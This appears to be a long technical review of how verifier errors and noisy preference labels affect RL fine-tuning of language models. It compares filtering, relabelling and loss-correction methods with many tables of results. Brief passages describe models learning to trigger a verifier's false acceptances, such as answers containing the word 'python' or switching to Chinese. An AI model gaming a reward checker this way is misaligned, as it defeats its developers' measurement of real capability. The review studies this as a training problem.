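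### Why all eight answers can fail

A problem may have a low pass rate because it is hard for the model, because the verifier rejects right answers, or because the reference answer is wrong. The table illustrates this with a problem that the model actually solves 10% of the time.

| Situation | Chance that an answer passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 10% | 43% |
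| Verifier rejects 30% of right answers at random | 7% | 56% |
| Verifier rejects every right answer in this format | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong reference answer, which the model gives 1% of the time | 1% | 92% |

A filter that uses only the rewards can't distinguish these cases. Drawing more answers helps with the first two. With 64 answers, the chance that all are rejected drops to 0.1% under a perfect verifier and 1% under random rejections. The chance stays at 100% if the verifier never accepts the format, even if the model solves the problem every time.

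Verifier errors can also keep problems in the training data that should be removed. If the reference answer is a mistake that the model makes 30% of the time, 94% of groups contain both passes and failures, so the filter keeps them and training teaches the mistake. If the model never solves a problem but the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, 15% of groups contain a pass. The filter keeps those groups, even though every pass in them is false. Errors can also make an easy problem look moderately hard. If the model always solves a problem but the verifier randomly rejects 30% of right answers, the measured pass rate is 70%, within the 20% to 80% range that Lambert describes as typical.

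### Training on the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested which problems are most useful when a developer can use only a tenth of the available data. They estimated each problem's pass rate from five or ten answers the model gave before training. They then ran GRPO separately on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth near the median, and a random tenth, with the same number of updates each time. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K) and tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

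| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

The hardest tenth did best in every row, with a large lead over the easiest tenth. But a developer without pass rates would choose problems at random, and on GSM8K the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. The leads were larger on the object task, though a tenth of its training data is only 12 problems.

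Pikus and colleagues explain the result by counting groups with mixed rewards. On GSM8K, 30–40% of groups from the hardest tenth of problems had mixed rewards, compared with 4–8% from the easiest tenth, which the models soon solved every time. Even on the hardest problems, therefore, most groups taught the models nothing.

They also tried the Qwen3-4B models on 15 much harder competition questions from AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each. The model trained on the hardest problems solved six questions (40.0%), while the untrained model solved five (33.3%). A difference of one question is very weak evidence that the benefit carries over to harder problems.

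These results are a reason not to set a high minimum pass rate. Many of the hardest problems probably had no passes in five attempts, and a filter applied before training would have removed them. However, GSM8K's answers are single numbers, which are easy to check. Gains of more than 30 points are also surprisingly large for school arithmetic, and some of the improvement may come from learning to present the final answer in the format the checker requires. If so, the models had already solved some of the "hard" problems but presented the answers badly.

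### How much wrong rewards matter

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that a faulty verifier mostly slows learning. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average of FPR. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is

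J/σ, where J = TPR − FPR.

If J is positive, training moves probability towards right answers, and noise affects only how fast this happens. When J is 0.5, the theory predicts that training takes about twice as many steps as it would without noise. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers to each. They treated the test results as ground truth and flipped them at random, independently for each answer. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

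| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning well. But Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes through the data are too few to show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up. For a developer with a fixed budget, even mild noise (J = 0.7) reduced the improvement by more than a quarter.

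Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers instead of random flips. Earlier research had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as much from a dataset made up entirely of its own wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checker had marked an equivalent form as wrong.

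They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent answers that the symbolic checker missed. The GPT-5 judge made no mistakes in the final sample of 100 they inspected by hand. This process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

Training on these wrong answers lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, three sets of mathematics problems, compared with training on correct answers. The result was about the same as rewarding any answer the model put in the required box. The loss grew with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Dropping equal-reward groups didn't help. With half of the reference answers wrong, *DAPO* and four other improved algorithms did about as well as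 plain GRPO, and all five scored 3 to 7 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real mistakes, using BIRD, a dataset of problems whose answers are database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

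The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. When a reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts any answer that repeats the mistake. TPR is zero and FPR is positive, so J is negative for that problem, and Rad and colleagues' own theory predicts harm. The average J across the dataset can still be positive, which hides these problems.

This may also explain why dynamic sampling failed. The wrong reference answers were mistakes the model tends to make, so some of its answers matched them and many groups had mixed rewards. The model earned 149% more reward on average from wrong reference answers than from correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop because training rewards the model for errors it already tends to make.

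Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and reconcile the two papers similarly. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that, for such errors, a verifier's initial error rate doesn't fully explain the outcome. In one of its tests, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

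One result in the review is harder to explain. A Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed all the rewards for 40% of the problems, against 75.9% without reversals, even though J is −1 on the reversed problems. The model started at only 4.8%, so much of its improvement may have come from learning the answer format, which a poor reward can also teach. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the problems.

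### Verifier errors cluster by answer format

When a verifier rejects correct answers because of their format, a few kinds of problem lose nearly all their signal, whereas random rejections would remove some signal from every kind. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how four answer checkers for mathematics treat different formats by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

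Many of the failures were trivial. In the default configuration of Math-Verify, a popular checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections, often a full stop or line break after the answer. But it also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, and another checker rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots. Sets and intervals appeared in only 0.1% of the answers in the original datasets, so a checker could reject all of them there without visibly changing its average error rate. Xin therefore had to create more of them for the test.

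The figures above come from artificial rewrites, but *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined real answers from a small Qwen model, in 24,998 groups of eight. The verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard survey-sampling formula, eight answers therefore carry as much information about the verifier's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent answers. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.66 for intervals, but about zero for answers that differed only in their units.

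We would expect this correlation if the verifier tends to accept or reject a whole format. But difficulty could also produce it, because hard problems may lead to more errors of every kind, and Xin doesn't separate the two explanations. The practical effect was also small in one comparison. When she swapped one rule-based configuration for another, at least one answer switched between above and below average in no more than 0.83% of groups. This comparison doesn't detect errors that both configurations make.

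Gupta and Joshi report stronger evidence that errors are more common on hard problems. In one study, a language model that checked answers without a reference rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. That study didn't involve training, and a checker with a reference answer should do better on hard problems. Error rates also vary by subject. In another study, rule-based checkers accepted 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science.

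A model can sometimes learn to use the answer format a verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 0.5 but not 1/2, training will favour decimals, with little harm. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected English. A model can't adapt this way when the answer has only one natural form, such as a set of intervals.

### TinyV

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how many correct answers a rule-based verifier rejects, and built a small model to recover them. They sampled answers to problems in Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset, and kept the 226,000 that the verifier had rejected. Two language models both labeled 87,000 of these (38.5%) as correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found that 199 were correct. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference,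 followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

The rejections directly affected which groups a filter would drop. Early in GRPO training on 5,000 difficult problems, the verifier marked all eight answers wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. About three in ten of the groups the verifier marked entirely wrong therefore contained a right answer.

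TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judges whether an answer rejected by a rule-based verifier matches the reference. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 real and synthetic examples, half of them correct answers that the verifier had rejected. During reinforcement learning, TinyV runs only after the verifier rejects an answer, which adds about 6% overhead to training. This design can't catch wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and TinyV can accept more of them. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

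The table gives accuracy after training. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. A language model graded the responses to these problems. The last column averages accuracy on this set and three standard mathematics benchmarks. DeepScaleR is a training set with answers that are easy to check.

| Model | Training problems | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | Average |
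|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Rules | 58.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | Rules | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | Rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | Rules | 62.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | Rules | 55.8% | 56.6% |

TinyV helped most on problems whose answers are hard to verify. On the other three benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the rules had already rejected right answers, which favoured TinyV.

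The DeepScaleR rows are the closest thing to a test of avoiding rare formats altogether. Both models had their lowest HardVerify-Math scores after training only on easy-to-check answers, even though a rule-based verifier makes fewer mistakes on those. The gap of 6 to 7 points between the two rule-based runs probably overstates the effect of format, because the two training sets differ in other ways and half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math.

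### Coding tasks that a model never solves

The best evidence on what a pass-rate filter removes comes from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs for training coding agents. The agent reads a description of the bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests determine the reward. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited these tests and found one that relied on a private method the description never mentions, so it would reject a correct fix.

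Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every condition a fix must satisfy. If either flagged a condition as unfair, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix and at least one model considered the fix reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks were flawed.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at a training set of 512 tasks. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed all eight attempts at 77 of them, and 57 of those (74%) had flaws that the researchers could not repair. Among the tasks that the model sometimes solved, 20% had such flaws. Including flawed tasks that the researchers later repaired, the shares were 83% and 28%. Human annotators' labels from a separate project showed a similar gap, 61% and 21%. Some tasks were hard only because the description left something out.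 After the researchers added one sentence to a task that the model had never solved, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the 77 tasks with no passes and replaced them with tasks that the model sometimes solved, average scores on two held-out benchmarks didn't improve. Flawed tasks that the model never solves waste computation without misleading the model, because they almost never produce mixed rewards. The filter keeps the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, which do mislead it. These tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups with mixed rewards, with or without the filter.

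Removing or repairing flawed tasks worked better. Training on 512 audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks. These tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the original set, so the gains did not come from making the tasks easier.

The filter would also have removed the about 13 never-solved tasks in which the audit found no flaw. These tasks were hard but correct, and the model could probably learn to solve them. During training, the never-solved tasks that the audit kept began to earn rewards, while those it rejected as flawed stayed unsolved.

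Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, found the same kind of loss in mathematics, using a much smaller Qwen model. They tested the model on 218 problems that had been set aside because they earned no reward in at least one training run. Given 128 attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. Labels based on a few samples were generally unreliable. When the researchers used 8 to 16 answers per problem to pick out problems with a pass rate of at most 10%, and then repeated the procedure, only 63–73% of the problems picked at least once were picked both times. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 answers per problem.

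The filter therefore removes hard but correct problems. If it runs once before training, they are lost for good, but under dynamic sampling they are skipped only until the model improves or happens to solve them. It is less clear how much this loss harms training. Replacing the never-solved coding tasks neither helped nor clearly hurt, but only about 13 of the 512 tasks were both never solved and free of known flaws, too few for their loss to show clearly in a benchmark average.

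Problems with rare answer formats may be lost for longer, because neither luck nor a better model helps if the checker rejects every right answer. TinyV's results suggest that this lowers accuracy on problems with such answers. Before filtering, developers can have people or a stronger verifier check a sample of the problems with no passes, including some from each answer format. They should also check some problems with mixed results, because the model will train on any wrong rewards there.

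## Relabelling and correcting the loss instead of discarding pairs

Instead of dropping a doubtful pair, developers can reverse or soften its label, or keep the label and change the loss to allow for labelling errors. All of these methods keep the pair in the training data, so they might avoid the faults of filtering.

### Reversing labels

In the earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs, the selector misjudged 80 of the 200 hard pairs and disagreed with 94 of their labels. The table shows what happens to the hard pairs if developers reverse those labels instead of dropping the pairs.

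| Hard pairs | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 130 | 70 |
| After dropping the disagreements | 78 | 28 |
| After reversing the disagreements | 120 | 80 |

Among the 200 hard pairs, reversal corrects 42 wrong labels and makes 52 correct ones wrong. All 200 labels now match the selector's judgements, including its 80 mistakes. Reversal also fixes all 40 errors among the easy pairs, so the overall error rate falls from 11% to 8% even though the hard pairs have 10 more errors than before.

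Wang and colleagues limited this risk by reversing only the labels on pairs with the lowest preference strength, which is a pair's mean margin across ten reward models trained on the same data in different orders. Reward models trained on the 20% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest preference strength did worse than guessing. After the team reversed those labels, models trained on the same pairs did about as well as models trained on ordinary pairs.

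This result adds little to the earlier one, because a reward model trained on reversed labels learns roughly the opposite scores. If the original labels give 40% accuracy, the reversed ones should give about 60%. The result shows that most of the labels were wrong, but not that all of them were. GPT-4's choices matched 16% of the labels on the 500 weakest validation pairs. If GPT-4's choices were right, reversing all 500 labels would correct 418 and make the 82 correct ones wrong. Dropping the pairs would also lose those 82 correct labels, but it wouldn't train the model on their opposites.

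How often reversing a label is correct depends on the selector and the data. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by Skywork's best selectors, but reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7k did not help Gao and colleagues' model.

### Softening labels

Label smoothing replaces a label treated as certain with a probability, such as an 80% chance that the recorded choice is right. A follow-up by the same team, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), sets this probability separately for each pair, to σ(preference strength). The table applies the rule to the three dialogue pairs described earlier.

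| Pair | Preference strength | Target probability for the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.9999 |
| Running routine | 0.0027 | 0.501 |
| Studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.003 |

The rule almost completely reverses the label on the studying pair and trains the model to score the two running responses alike. It barely changes the address pair, but softening can help with strong pairs too. When the team trained a reward model on only the strongest tenth of pairs, its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it was learning superficial patterns. Softer labels slowed this overfitting.

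The loss is smallest when the new model's margin equals the preference strength, so the new model learns to copy the average of the ten old ones. The annotator's label affects the new model only through those ten models. If all ten favour long answers, the new model will too, because its loss includes no separate label that could correct them.

The team also tested an adaptive margin, which trains the reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by the pair's preference strength, without reversing any labels. They trained language models against each kind of reward model and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the answers with those from standard RLHF. The table gives wins and losses on 100 prompts per task; the remaining comparisons were ties.

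| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Soft labels from preference strength | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |
| Adaptive margin only | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |

Reversing labels greatly improved harmlessness but didn't improve helpfulness. On summaries, the adaptive margin did best without correcting any labels. The model trained on soft labels won 55.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, but its answers were 14% longer than those from standard RLHF, which may account for some of the wins. None of these comparisons includes a model trained without the weakest pairs, so they don't show whether relabelling works better than filtering.

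### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Reversal and softening rely on a model's opinion of each pair. Loss correction can instead use a single number, the flip rate e, which is the chance that a label is the reverse of the true one. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies the same smoothing to every pair:

cDPO loss = (1 − e) × loss on the given label + e × loss on the reversed label.

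Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result. Their method is called rDPO:

rDPO loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose e is 0.2 and the model scores the better response in a pair 2 points higher. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is flipped. With the right label, the cDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 2.13 = 0.53, and the rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6 = −0.54.

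| Loss | Right label | Flipped label | Average with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| cDPO | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| rDPO | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

The average rDPO loss is 0.13, exactly what ordinary DPO would give on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any margin and any flip rate below one half. rDPO therefore corrects for the way random flips shrink margins. If 88% of people prefer a response, the true margin is 2. With 20% flips, ordinary DPO would learn a margin of about 1.0 and rDPO would learn 2.0. cDPO would learn only 0.6, because it softens labels that the flips have already softened, but it does stop the model from becoming certain about any single label.

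The rDPO loss is correct on average over many labels, but most pairs have only one label. For a single pair, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so a model that can memorise pairs can still fit the flipped ones. With e at 0.2, rDPO also adds 1/3 to every pair's gradient weight. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this strengthens the updates in the wrong direction from flipped pairs. The method relies on correctly labelled pairs to outweigh the flipped ones.

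One test of rDPO trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively and used a sentiment classifier's score as the truth. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The test used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the close pairs on which people make most of their errors.

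The flip rate in Anthropic's dialogues is unknown, so the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. With that value, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting level by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared rDPO with DPO on three datasets, using two language models. With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO had the higher win rate in all six cases, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. With no added flips, it had the lower win rate in all six, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Correcting the loss evidently helps when many labels are wrong, but it can hurt when few are.

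### Why one flip rate isn't enough

Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are clear and have 2% wrong labels, while the other half are close and have 38%. The average error rate is 20%, so a developer sets e, the error rate rDPO assumes, to 0.2. In effect, rDPO takes the share s of labels that favour the better response and converts it to (s − e)/(1 − 2e).

| | Clear pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
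| Labels that favour the better response | 98% | 62% |
| After correction with e = 0.2 | 130% | 70% |
| After correction with each group's own rate | 100% | 100% |

A share of 130% is impossible, and training on it pushes the margins of the clear pairs up without limit, even though those pairs hardly need correction. The close pairs do need it, but they get too little and still behave as if 30% of their labels were wrong.

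Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts the rate from the lengths of the responses, how probable the language model finds them, and their implicit rewards. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the loss is

−log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)].

A single loss formula can correct for label noise, filter out a pair or reverse its label, depending on the pair's estimated flip rate. At a rate of 0.5, the pair has no effect on training, as if a filter had dropped it. Above 0.5, training favours the response the annotator rejected.

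The difficulty is estimating the flip rate e. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the estimated flip rates converge if the model's preferences are right. Neither proof shows that both will become right when they are learned together. If the labels on some kind of pair split 62 to 38, the labels alone don't show whether the 38% are errors or a minority's preference.

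### ROPO combines correction with filtering

ROPO changes the loss and also drops pairs. It adds a second term, σ(−margin), to the DPO loss and gives it 14 times the weight of the DPO term in the main experiments. Because this second term cannot exceed 1, a pair whose label strongly conflicts with the model's ranking has less influence than under DPO. The table compares gradient weights, with the flip rate e set to 0.2 for the methods that use one.

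| Method | Margin of 2 | Margin of −2 | Margin of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| FA-DPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

FA-DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 almost no weight, even though it estimates only a 20% chance that the label is wrong. A hard but correct pair can therefore stay in the dataset and contribute almost nothing to training. rDPO gives such a pair the most weight, but it gives mislabelled pairs with the same margin just as much.

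Liang and colleagues prove that random label flips at rates below 50% don't change which model is best under ROPO's added term, but that model is certain of every choice that a majority prefers. A 51% preference becomes 100%, which loses the same information as filtering out dissenting votes. The DPO part of the loss counteracts this, and the researchers suggest that keeping it may help avoid discrimination against minorities.

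ROPO alternates between training and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test on summaries, 60% of the pairs it dropped had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when using the ordinary DPO loss to select them. To keep the prompts, ROPO samples three new answers to each dropped prompt. It pairs each new answer with each of the two original responses, labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the smallest loss to the data. This replaces the annotator's judgement with an easy comparison, and the new label is wrong if the model's new answer is better than the original.

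The table shows what each part contributed to Mistral-7B's win rate on UltraFeedback.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| New loss, filter and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Liang and colleagues' new loss gained 3.7 points and their filter added another 1.7. Most of the protection against random flips therefore came without dropping any pairs, although they call filtering the most effective part of their method.

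### Estimating error rates from a small checked set

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of checked labels to estimate how likely each of the others is to be wrong. Like SelectiveRM, their method works with single responses labelled 1 for high quality or 0 for low. It estimates two error rates for each response: u, the chance that annotators label it 0 if it is truly a 1, and v, the chance that they label it 1 if it is truly a 0. Training has four steps:

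1. A small network predicts u and v from a language model's representation of the prompt and response.
2. The method converts each recorded label r into an estimate of the true label, (r − v)/(1 − u − v).
3. Optimal transport matches these estimates to the checked labels of similar responses, and training adjusts the small network to reduce the cost of the match.
4. The reward model trains on all the unchecked labels with a loss corrected by the estimated rates.

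Suppose annotators record a true 1 as 0 with probability u = 0.3, and a true 0 as 1 with probability v = 0.1. The correction replaces a recorded 1 with 1.5 and a recorded 0 with −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but on average the corrected values equal the true label. If the true label is 1, the average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.17) ≈ 1. If it is 0, the average is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.17) ≈ 0.

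For a response labelled 1, the corrected loss is

[(1 − v) × loss for label 1 − u × loss for label 0] / (1 − u − v).

For a response labelled 0, the two labels swap places, and so do u and v. When both rates equal e, this is the rDPO formula.

Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training labels as the checked set and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. The table gives R² on clean test labels. TrainRef is the best of the older methods that use checked labels.

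| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| CleanRM with one global error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, plain training did worse than always predicting the average, and Co-teaching barely beat that baseline. Plain training scored 0.087 in the SelectiveRM tests, which flipped labels uniformly, but the two tests may have corrupted different numbers of labels. Most of CleanRM's advantage over the version with one global error rate came from estimating a rate for each response. But SelectiveRM, which leaves some labels out, came fairly close to CleanRM without any checked labels. These results support error rates that vary by example more clearly than they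 support keeping every label.

The form of the correction also mattered. A version with rates for each response but a loss like FA-DPO's had an R² of 0.232 on HelpSteer. The full method also produced safer language models. After GRPO training on PKU-SafeRLHF rewards, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench with the full method, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with plain training.

Pan and colleagues simulated all of the label noise, and their "checked" labels were the dataset's original ones, including any mistakes in them. In a real project, people would have to check the labels, and they too would find the hard examples difficult. Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

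### What correction keeps, and what it can still lose

In the 1,000-pair example, loss correction with a flip rate of 0.35 for the hard pairs would keep the 52 correct labels that the filter dropped, without using the selector to judge them. But it can't recover all of their value. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate, for a simplified kind of model, that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels. By that rule, the 200 hard pairs are worth about 18 clean ones.

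Correction is also sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rate when the true rate is high. If 40% of the labels on some kind of pair are wrong, an estimate of 45% gives a corrected share of labels favouring the better response of 150%, and an estimate of 35% gives 83%, instead of the correct 100%. An accurate estimate matters most for hard pairs, but a small checked set may contain very few of them. Checking 5% of the roughly one hundred Rust pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would give about five.

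The checkers' tastes can also erase a minority view. Suppose annotators label brief answers "high" 30% of the time because some of them, like Ana, prefer brevity. If the checkers label every brief answer "low", CleanRM should estimate v at 0.3 for brief answers. The corrected share of "high" labels is then (0.3 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or zero. The retention rate is 100%, so all of Ana's labels are still in the training data, but on average the correction cancels her preference. Developers who use these methods therefore need to compare the reward model's judgements with each group's labels, as well as count how many labels remain.
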